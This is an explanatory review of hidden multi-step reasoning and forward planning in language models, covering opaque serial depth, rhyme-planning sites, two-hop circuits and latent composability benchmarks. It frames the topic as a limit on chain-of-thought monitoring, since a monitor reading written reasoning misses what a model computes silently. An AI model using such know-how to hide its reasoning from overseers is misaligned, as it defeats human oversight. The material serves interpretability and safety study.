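# Hidden multi-step reasoning and forward planning in neural networks, from small models to frontier models

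## How a transformer computes, and how hidden steps are found

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a neural network carries out in its activations, the numbers it produces between input and output, without writing down any of the steps. For example, a language model may complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" after working out that the state is Texas, without writing "Texas". In forward planning, the model forms an internal representation of a word several words before writing it, and that representation causes it to write the word.

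Hidden reasoning and forward planning matter in practice because developers oversee AI models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as text before it answers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the chain of thought a valuable tool for oversight. A monitor who reads only this text will miss anything the model can work out without writing it down. Researchers have looked for hidden steps in chess and puzzle networks and in language models of many sizes, and the results often depend on the model's size.

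### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. One run from input tokens to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the software uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

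Each token position has one vector that passes through every layer. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each position it gives weights to the current and earlier positions and copies in a weighted mixture of what is there. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, leaving aside a rescaling step:

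h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as the layer receives it. Layers only add to the stream, so at any layer it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. A result from layer 5 can stay in the stream until layer 20 uses it. The survey also describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions and MLPs often retrieve facts. One such fact would be that Dallas is in Texas.

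### Why the number of layers limits dependent steps

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, meaning that answering it takes two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. The unstated link between them, Texas, is called the bridge entity. A layer can look up the capital of Texas only if an earlier part of the network has put Texas into the stream. Each additional step needs more layers, and the network has a fixed number of them. This limits its serial depth, the number of computations it can do one after another before it must produce an answer.

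Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define this limit precisely in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network into a circuit of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, and measure the longest path from input to output. Adding n numbers counts as about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added in parallel. "Opaque" serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through an interpretable point, such as a written token. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. A single layer uses many of these arithmetic steps, so the figures do not mean that the model can chain thousands of facts.

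For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and an input of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues offer an approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With d = 4,096, each layer adds 75 steps for an input of 1,024 tokens and 85 for an input of about a million. Making the input a thousand times longer therefore increases the depth by 13 per cent, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

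Extra token positions add parallel computation, because each position has its own pass through the whole stack of layers. Some models can use even filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, in this way. But extra positions cannot carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, because information inside an ordinary transformer moves only up through the layers and forward through the positions. To return a result to the early layers, the model has to write it out, so that the last layer's output becomes a token and enters the first layer as input. A chain of thought gives the model more serial steps in this way. A looped transformer gets them without writing, by applying the same block of layers several times.

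Complexity theory gives some reason to think the limit matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves efficiently, including planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. But the theory concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so it does not rule out a two-step deduction, or a plan a few moves long, in a network with several dozen layers.

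### One forward pass or many

Hidden reasoning is often described as happening "in a single forward pass", a phrase that covers two rather different situations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied both in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In the Dallas example, the answer is the next token, so both hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, have to fit into the pass that produces it.

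In a rhyming couplet, by contrast, the model writes the second line over many passes, one for each token. Claude 3.5 Haiku forms a representation of a possible rhyme word, such as "rabbit", while it processes the newline that ends the first line. That pass outputs only the first token of the second line, and the rhyme comes several passes later.

The plan remains available until the final word because attention in these models never uses later tokens. New tokens therefore cannot change the activations at earlier positions, so the software caches what attention needs from those positions and rereads it on each later pass. When Lindsey and colleagues altered the rhyme features at one position after another, only the change at the newline affected the final word. Researchers call such a place a planning site, meaning a layer and token position whose activation causally determines a later word.

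The cache does not remove the depth limit. Attention in layer 10 can read only what the streams at earlier positions contained after layer 9. If a plan takes forty layers to form at the newline, later passes can use it only from layer 41 onward.

### Reading activations: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete 1,200 rhyming couplets and recorded the models' activations. They trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to take the activation at the newline and predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write. They kept the other 200 for testing.

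A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that any later layer uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used artificial data to show that probes could recover a property considerably better than chance even when it was distributed as random noise and could not have helped with the network's task. A flexible probe can also learn to compute the answer itself. To check for this, researchers can train the probe on random labels, which is called a control task. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

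The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and passes it straight through the model's output layer, as if the computation had ended there, to see which tokens score highest. It needs no training. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads A B C A B, where the right continuation is C. The lens may show C among the top twenty candidates at layer 6 but in first place only at layer 12.

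The logit lens can give a blank or nonsensical readout even when a middle layer holds the relevant information, because that layer may store it in a format the output layer does not share. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a translation for each layer. But because it is trained to match the model's final output, it tends to skip the intermediate results that matter for studying two-hop reasoning. The more recent Jacobian lens instead estimates how an activation influences the model's later outputs, averaged over many prompts. It works on single tokens and gives noisy readings in early layers.

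### Changing activations: patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and measure the effect on the output. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright". Ma and Rui overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the activation from a couplet that has a different rhyme, then let the model finish the line. If the model now tends to write the other rhyme, the activation at that layer and position affects which rhyme it writes.

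Patching is most likely to mislead when a patch has no effect, because networks often carry the same information along several routes and changing one of them can leave the output unchanged. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, one at a time, and no single head had a measurable effect. When they replaced the outputs of five heads together, the model switched to the other rhyme in 46 per cent of its completions.

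Steering adds a direction to the activations, or rescales a feature already present in them, to change what the model does. Earlier researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that such success does not mean the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal, or its only one. Lindsey and colleagues had to apply synonym features at six times their usual activation, a strength they call unnatural, to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym. An effect produced by such strong steering is good evidence of what a feature can do, but weaker evidence of its ordinary role.

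### Tracing a computation: transcoders and attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To get around this, researchers train a transcoder, an auxiliary model that receives the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by reading the text that activates it most. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, including some for Texas.

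A transcoder can lack a feature for something the model represents. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether Claude sometimes does not plan or their transcoder had no feature for some of the words.

An attribution graph maps how the active features on one prompt influence each other and the output. On the Dallas prompt, the graph leads from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. These and the "capital" features then lead to a group that promotes the output "Austin". Because the graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing features in Claude and checking whether the effects match the graph.

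The method's main limitation is that it treats the attention weights from the original run as fixed, so the graph cannot show why the model attended to one position rather than another. In a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by redirecting attention, and the graph does not show it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

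### Why a decodable future word is not yet a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reserve the word "planning" for an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Several earlier studies counted it as planning when a model's future words could be predicted from its present activations. Hanna and Ameisen reject that inference, using the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens from its activations, since the current number fixes all the later ones. But the model can produce the sequence by adding two each time, without representing where it is going.

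Real models can also contain information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme from the newline activation in the largest models they tested from three open families: Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching at the newline switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's completions, but had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that attention from the newline to that word may copy rhyme information to the newline, where no later computation uses it. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the newline.

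### What "scale" mixes together

Claims that an ability appears "with scale" usually refer to the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network. Larger models tend to differ in other ways too, including serial depth, which need not grow in proportion to parameter count. Adding layers raises serial depth, but widening them adds parameters with little effect on depth. In the formula above, doubling d adds four steps per layer. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 27 times the parameters of the 1-billion version but about 2.6 times the depth bound. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, probably have lower depth than conventional models, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

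Training data matters because a model cannot chain facts it never learned. The training method may matter as much. Some developers train models to fold several written reasoning steps into one forward pass. This increases the amount of hidden reasoning, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the network's depth stays the same. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but have not tested, that reinforcement learning could put more pressure on a model to plan than ordinary pre-training does. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own earlier words, while pre-training always supplies the correct ones.

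The effect of size is easier to isolate within one model family, so Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Even within a family, depth and width can grow along with the parameter count. Comparisons across families are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, yet only the Gemma model has a planning site at the newline, so parameter count alone cannot explain the difference.

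Outsiders do not know the size of most closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Anthropic describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as lightweight but gives no parameter count, so outsiders cannot plot its rhyme planning against model size alongside results from Qwen or Llama.

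Researchers study small proxy models to learn about larger ones, partly because all the tools above need access to activations, which outsiders have only for open models. The other reason is the computing resources required. Training transcoders for a new model takes, in Ma and Rui's words, "effectively a second training run". With transcoders already available, Hanna and Ameisen's experiments can run on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, though the pair recommend three terabytes of disk space. They add that circuit work on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare.

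How well a small model serves as a proxy for a larger one depends on the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which the circuits for multi-hop questions in Gemma-2 2B, a very small model by current standards, looked similar to those in Claude. For rhyme planning, however, Ma and Rui found the newline planning site in Gemma-3-27B but in none of the smaller Gemma-3 models, so a researcher who had studied only the smaller ones would have concluded that Gemma does not plan at the newline.

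## How a model answers a two-hop question in one pass

When a language model completes "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing intermediate steps, researchers can often trace the computation through its layers. In the early layers, the model retrieves the bridge entity, John Lennon, at the word "Imagine". In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last token, "is". In the later layers, the model retrieves Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono, at that token. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found this sequence in six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

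A model can also get the right answer without identifying Lennon as an intermediate step. It may have memorised a similar sentence, or it may associate "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model made two hops, so the studies below look for the bridge entity inside the network.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas, with some contribution from features for "state", activate a group of Texas features. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital city without favouring any particular one. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting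 on the output directly and partly by activating "say Austin" features.

The graph also connects the Dallas features directly to the "say Austin" features, bypassing Texas. Both routes are active on the same prompt and favour the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude does reason in two steps here, but also uses a shortcut.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in Claude itself by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Claude complete the sentence with something that was not a capital.

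The changes in Claude's answers are better evidence than the changes in its other features, because the suppression technique does not force the answers to agree with the graph. Effects on other features before a chosen layer have to agree with it, because the technique holds activations fixed up to that layer.

If the answer depends on Texas, replacing Texas with another state should change it. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, since the prompt still contained "Dallas".

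Some swaps needed a stronger injection to change the answer. In these cases the injected features represented places other than US states, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest may fit less naturally into the circuit. The swaps show that the state features can determine the answer, but they don't measure how much of Claude's usual preference for "Austin" comes through the Texas features rather than the shortcut.

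### The same circuit in smaller open models

Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model with 26 layers, has a similar circuit. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on it with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for producing attribution graphs. They found Texas features at the "Dallas" token, multiplied their activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. This changed the model's top answer from "Austin", with a probability of 44 per cent, to "Sacramento", with 30 per cent, and "Austin" fell to 9 per cent. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of Gemma-2 2B with Claude is based on this result.

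In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) extended the swap to all 50 US states, again in Gemma-2 2B. For each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, they suppressed features of the first state and amplified features of the second. The model switched to the intended capital in 72.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent when they used the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers.

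The 72.8 per cent is a generous figure for the two-hop circuit. Birardi and Paulo could swap features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these, and counted the best combination for each pair. They also searched for a better steering strength when the default one failed. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the gap between the two figures is still meaningful. But swapping the "Austin" features directly can succeed without involving the state, so not every success is evidence that the model passes through the bridge entity.

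The same procedure worked in 77.8 per cent of pairs for questions about the author of a book containing a given character, but in only 41.7 per cent for the founder of the company behind a product and 18.9 per cent for the first name of a painting's creator. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the weaker results came from their way of grouping features, the attribution graphs or the transcoder. In three of the four kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more than the chosen ones did. Making a model stop saying "Austin" is therefore weak evidence of having found the right features, and making it say "Sacramento" is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

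Results from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are less clear-cut. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic way of labelling attribution graphs, includes steering results for each group of features on the Dallas question. For several groups, steering leaves the probability of "Austin" at 95 to 97 per cent. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduces it to 52.7 per cent, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1 per cent. "Austin" may remain the top answer because the model has another route to it, as Claude does, or because the group leaves out some of the relevant features. Steering the group labelled "capital city first token" makes the model complete the first hop and give the bridge entity, "Texas", as its answer, with a probability of 93.4 per cent.

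The Dallas prompt is one hand-picked example. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports on 100 questions of the same form, 50 with a US state as the bridge entity and 50 with a country. An automatic labelling system found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. Human reviewers found such features in two of the remaining three. An intermediate step seems to be the norm for questions about capitals. However, capitals are very well known, and Birardi and Paulo's results for products and paintings suggest the same may not hold for every subject.

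### Early tests on LLaMA-2

An earlier study with far more varied questions, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), found much weaker evidence for the second hop. The researchers built TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types, and used it to test three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. One question is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", in which the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

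Their test of the first hop uses the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". At each layer l they calculate a recall score for Stevie Wonder:

recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) W_U), taken at the first token of the name

Here x_l is the activation after layer l, LayerNorm is the rescaling step before the output layer, and W_U is the matrix that turns an activation into a score for every token. The researchers then compare this recall score with the score from a prompt that does not refer to Stevie Wonder. One version of that prompt replaces the entity ("the singer of 'Thriller'"), and the other replaces the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). The model passes if the original prompt gives the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

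The second test asks whether the model makes use of Stevie Wonder once it has recalled him. Yang and colleagues compare the model's predictions for the two-hop question with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is higher when the two sets of predictions are more alike:

consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

The predictions for the one-hop and two-hop prompts are p₁ and p₂, and H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts the other. Yang and colleagues then nudge the activation in the direction that most increases recall of Stevie Wonder:

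x̂_l = x_l + α∇recall(x_l)

The model passes if consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. The chance level is again one half, which they confirmed with a randomly initialised model.

The table gives the share of questions passed at the best layer for each model.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, replacing the entity | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, replacing the relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
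| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The larger models recalled the bridge entity more often but were no better at using it. When Yang and colleagues replaced the relation, the share of questions that passed both tests (chance is 0.25) was 0.38 at 7 billion parameters and 0.43 at 70 billion. When they replaced the entity, the share was 0.46 at 7 billion and did not grow with model size.

A model can pass both tests and still give the wrong answer, so these figures don't measure accuracy. The tests also record only the direction of a change, so a negligible increase counts as much as a large one. But they examine one layer at a time and could miss a computation spread over several, so Yang and colleagues think their figures may understate the models' ability.

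The scores behind these averages also varied widely between types of question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the first-hop score exceeded 0.8 for 34 of the 52 types when Yang and colleagues replaced the entity, while the second-hop score did so for only five. In the best case, 12 types showed what they call strong evidence of both hops. They write in their abstract that the model uses the pathway in more than 80 per cent of prompts of such types, but the threshold for passing both tests was 0.64, the square of 0.8.

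### Where each hop takes place

Biran and colleagues wanted to find the layer at which each hop finishes. They wrote 82,020 two-hop questions and tried to remove those that each model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped the "Imagine" question if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then took a sample of questions that the model answered correctly, and another of questions that it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

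They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself describes what an activation contains. They inserted an activation from the two-hop question into a second prompt, which lists names followed by short descriptions and ends in "x". The inserted activation replaced the one for "x". If the model then wrote "John Lennon", they concluded that the activation encoded him. Patchscopes can reveal an entity in early layers where the logit lens does not yet rank it among the top tokens.

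The next table shows the average layer at which Biran and colleagues first detected each stage, for questions the models answered correctly. The bridge entity appears at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the final answer appears at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Total layers | Bridge entity found | Information reaches last token | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
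| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

The stages occur in the same order in all six models. To test for the middle stage, Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the end of the description, over seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model stopped giving the right answer. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token itself. At least one of their methods detected the transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions.

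The averages cover only the questions on which Patchscopes succeeded. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the description for 46 to 75 per cent of the questions answered correctly, depending on the model. For the rest, the model may have used a shortcut that the filtering did not remove, or Patchscopes may have missed an entity that was there. Biran and colleagues expect that other pathways exist.

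### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

The order of the hops matters because a transformer stores facts in particular layers. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", Lennon's name is in the prompt, so the model can start looking up his spouse in its early layers. In the two-hop version, information about Lennon reaches the last token only partway through the network. If the layers that hold the fact about his spouse come before that point, the model has already run them and cannot run them again in the same pass.

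Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They run the model on a question it gets wrong and save one token's activation from a later layer. They then run the same question again, insert the saved activation at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. Because the early layers now start with a partly processed activation, the missing fact can potentially be retrieved on this second attempt. The method adds no outside information and doesn't change the model's weights.

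At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token patched. The highest figure came from Pythia 6.9B with a patch at the end of the description. In Llama 3 70B the figure was about 57 per cent at either token, so the problem also affects deep networks.

These percentages show that the model could have answered many of the questions it failed if it had been given another pass through layers it already had. They do not describe a practical way to improve a model, because Biran and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and counted a question as repaired if any of them worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 ways to choose a later and an earlier layer, and someone who did not already know the answer would not know which to use.

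Biran and colleagues also report that models generally resolve the bridge entity later on questions they get wrong. Back-patching supports this better than the average layers do. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appears on average at layer 11.9 on failed questions and 8.9 on correct ones, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appears slightly earlier on failed questions. A late first hop can explain some failures, but others seem to begin after the first hop.

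On this account, a model would need to store many facts twice to combine any two it knows, in early layers for the first hop and in later layers for the second. Extra layers would help only if training put the right facts in them. This might explain why the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 recalled bridge entities more often than the smaller versions but did not use them better, though this is conjecture.

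*Back Attention* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing each hop into two steps. In the model it analyses, layers 7 to 20 turn an entity's name into a set of features, and layers 20 to 31 combine those features with a relation to find the next entity. On failed two-hop questions, features of the bridge entity arrive at layer 28, leaving only layers 28 to 31 for the second lookup. These late features also make the bridge entity a more likely output, so the model tends to answer with it, much as Llama 3.1 8B answered "Texas" when *ADAG* steered its "capital" features.

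The two studies disagree about when the first hop finishes. In the three 32-layer models, Biran and colleagues find the bridge entity on average between layers 5 and 9, well before the range in which *Back Attention* places the lookup. Some of the difference may come from the tools, since *Back Attention* measures contributions to output scores, and Patchscopes can detect an entity before it appears in those scores.

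The order of the steps is easier to see in models trained specifically on multi-hop questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses probes to find each bridge entity in a chain, then checks its role with activation patching. The patches come from questions that differ in only one entity of the chain, so the effect of each hop can be measured separately. The results indicate that the models look up the bridge entities one after another as the activations move up through the layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the logit lens shows the change from the first hop to the second at layer 5 of the model studied. Above that layer, the final answer becomes more likely at the token for the second relation.

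A model can also carry out two hops using facts in its prompt, which it does not need to have stored in particular layers. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) finds that a small transformer trained on this task copies related entities together in its first layer, then uses attention to follow one link in each later layer. A chain of k links therefore takes k + 1 layers. Training tended to produce this sequential mechanism in these experiments, although a different one could in theory use fewer layers.

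## Two-hop accuracy without written reasoning, from small models to large ones

Researchers can measure hidden two-hop reasoning by asking a model two-hop questions, requiring an immediate answer and counting how many it gets right. They also ask about each fact separately, because a model cannot work out the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without having learned who performed the song. Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly, counting only those for which it gets both single facts right. The test needs no access to activations, so it works on closed models as well as open ones.

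### How a model can score without combining facts

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly because it has memorised the combined fact or because it associates the question's subject with the answer. Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted them in 1984, but a model that associates Johansson with the United States will give the same answer without working out the year. It might also name the United States only because that is a frequent answer to questions about countries.

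The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) includes a task that asks where a product's maker is headquartered. For the Toyota Alphard, a car, the answer is the city of Toyota, so a model can answer correctly by copying a word from the question.

Researchers can rule all this out by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through extra training. These models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models therefore seem to handle invented facts differently from those they learn in ordinary training, so a test built only on invented facts may underestimate what a model can do. In most of the studies below, researchers use real facts and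 try to remove questions a model could answer by a shortcut.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model answers two single questions correctly but fails the question that combines them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Larger models improved faster on the single questions than on the combined ones, so the gap did not shrink with size.

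Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test on newer models with 18 tasks, some factual and some not. The tasks included giving the birth year of a book's author, translating the opposite of a word into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten examples that showed only inputs and final answers. They calculated the gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose single steps it can do, so it equals one minus latent composability.

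On four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter one. In OLMo 2, another open family, it fell from 74 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 32 billion. In both families, each increase in size brought a smaller improvement, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama 3 model showed no improvement over the 70-billion one.

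These tasks did not exclude shortcuts, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs that models used them. They used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result in Llama 3 3B on questions it answered correctly. When the model gave the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so a rising score does not necessarily mean that the model takes two hops more often.

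### SOCRATES and shortcut control

Later in 2024, Yang and colleagues followed their LLaMA-2 tests with SOCRATES, a dataset built to control for shortcuts, and tested 41 models on it. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed cases that a model might get right by guessing a frequent answer or matching part of a name.

The filter can't be perfect for closed models, because their developers don't publish the training text. It can also discard genuine successes, since a model that has seen Johansson and the United States mentioned together may still have used 1984 to reach the answer.

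Latent composability on SOCRATES is a simple ratio:

latent composability = (questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer correct) / (questions with both single facts correct)

OpenAI's GPT-4o combined slightly more pairs of facts than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 438 successes to 434, but its latent composability was lower, at 7.6 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent. This is because GPT-4o knew both facts for more questions, about 5,760 (438 / 0.076) compared with about 5,170 (434 / 0.084) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

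Counting only the questions whose component facts a model knows keeps missing knowledge from being scored as a failure to reason. But it also means that models are scored on different sets of questions. If a model knows obscure facts that other models don't, its score includes questions about those facts, which may be harder to combine. This complicates comparisons within a model family, since the larger versions usually know more.

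Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested GPT-4o and found a gap of 49 per cent, which corresponds to a composability of 51 per cent. Shortcuts can't explain all of the difference from 7.6 per cent, because the two studies used different tasks and prompts. Still, the difference shows that a single accuracy figure means little without a description of the questions used to measure it.

The type of bridge entity mattered more than the model. The best models reached a latent composability of about 80 per cent when the bridge was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored close to 5 per cent overall, so country questions can make up only a small part of the total.

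Yang and colleagues found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on question types with higher composability. This suggests that many year questions go wrong at the first hop, even though the model can state the year when asked for it directly. It is less clear why countries are so much easier. A model may retrieve a person's or a university's country as soon as it reads the name, because the country is relevant to much of what a text is likely to mention next. A birth year is useful less often. This explanation is plausible but would need its own test.

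### Closed frontier models

Recent closed models are harder to test because many of them reason before they answer, and the user may not see that reasoning. Even a modest amount of reasoning can change the result. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a compositionality gap of 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, which could use up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, and 49 per cent for GPT-4o, which answered directly. They caution that they cannot identify the cause of the difference because both models are proprietary.

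The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested closed models on new questions in a January 2026 post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Others use a number to pick out a US state or the winner of an award. Greenblatt chose combinations too odd for a model to have memorised, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. He also left out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may recognise as Andrew Johnson without a separate lookup.

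For two of the models, the table shows the percentage of questions each answered correctly. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions correctly. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single-hop questions correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain its failures. When allowed to reason in writing, it answered 96.8 per cent of the whole set correctly.

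A response counted as correct only if it began with the answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users cannot switch off, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply himself, limited the output to 20 tokens and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini might still have produced reasoning that the service he used did not return. He estimates a little under a 10 per cent chance that this greatly inflated the results. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports this estimate, since a model that could reason in hidden text should have solved many of them.

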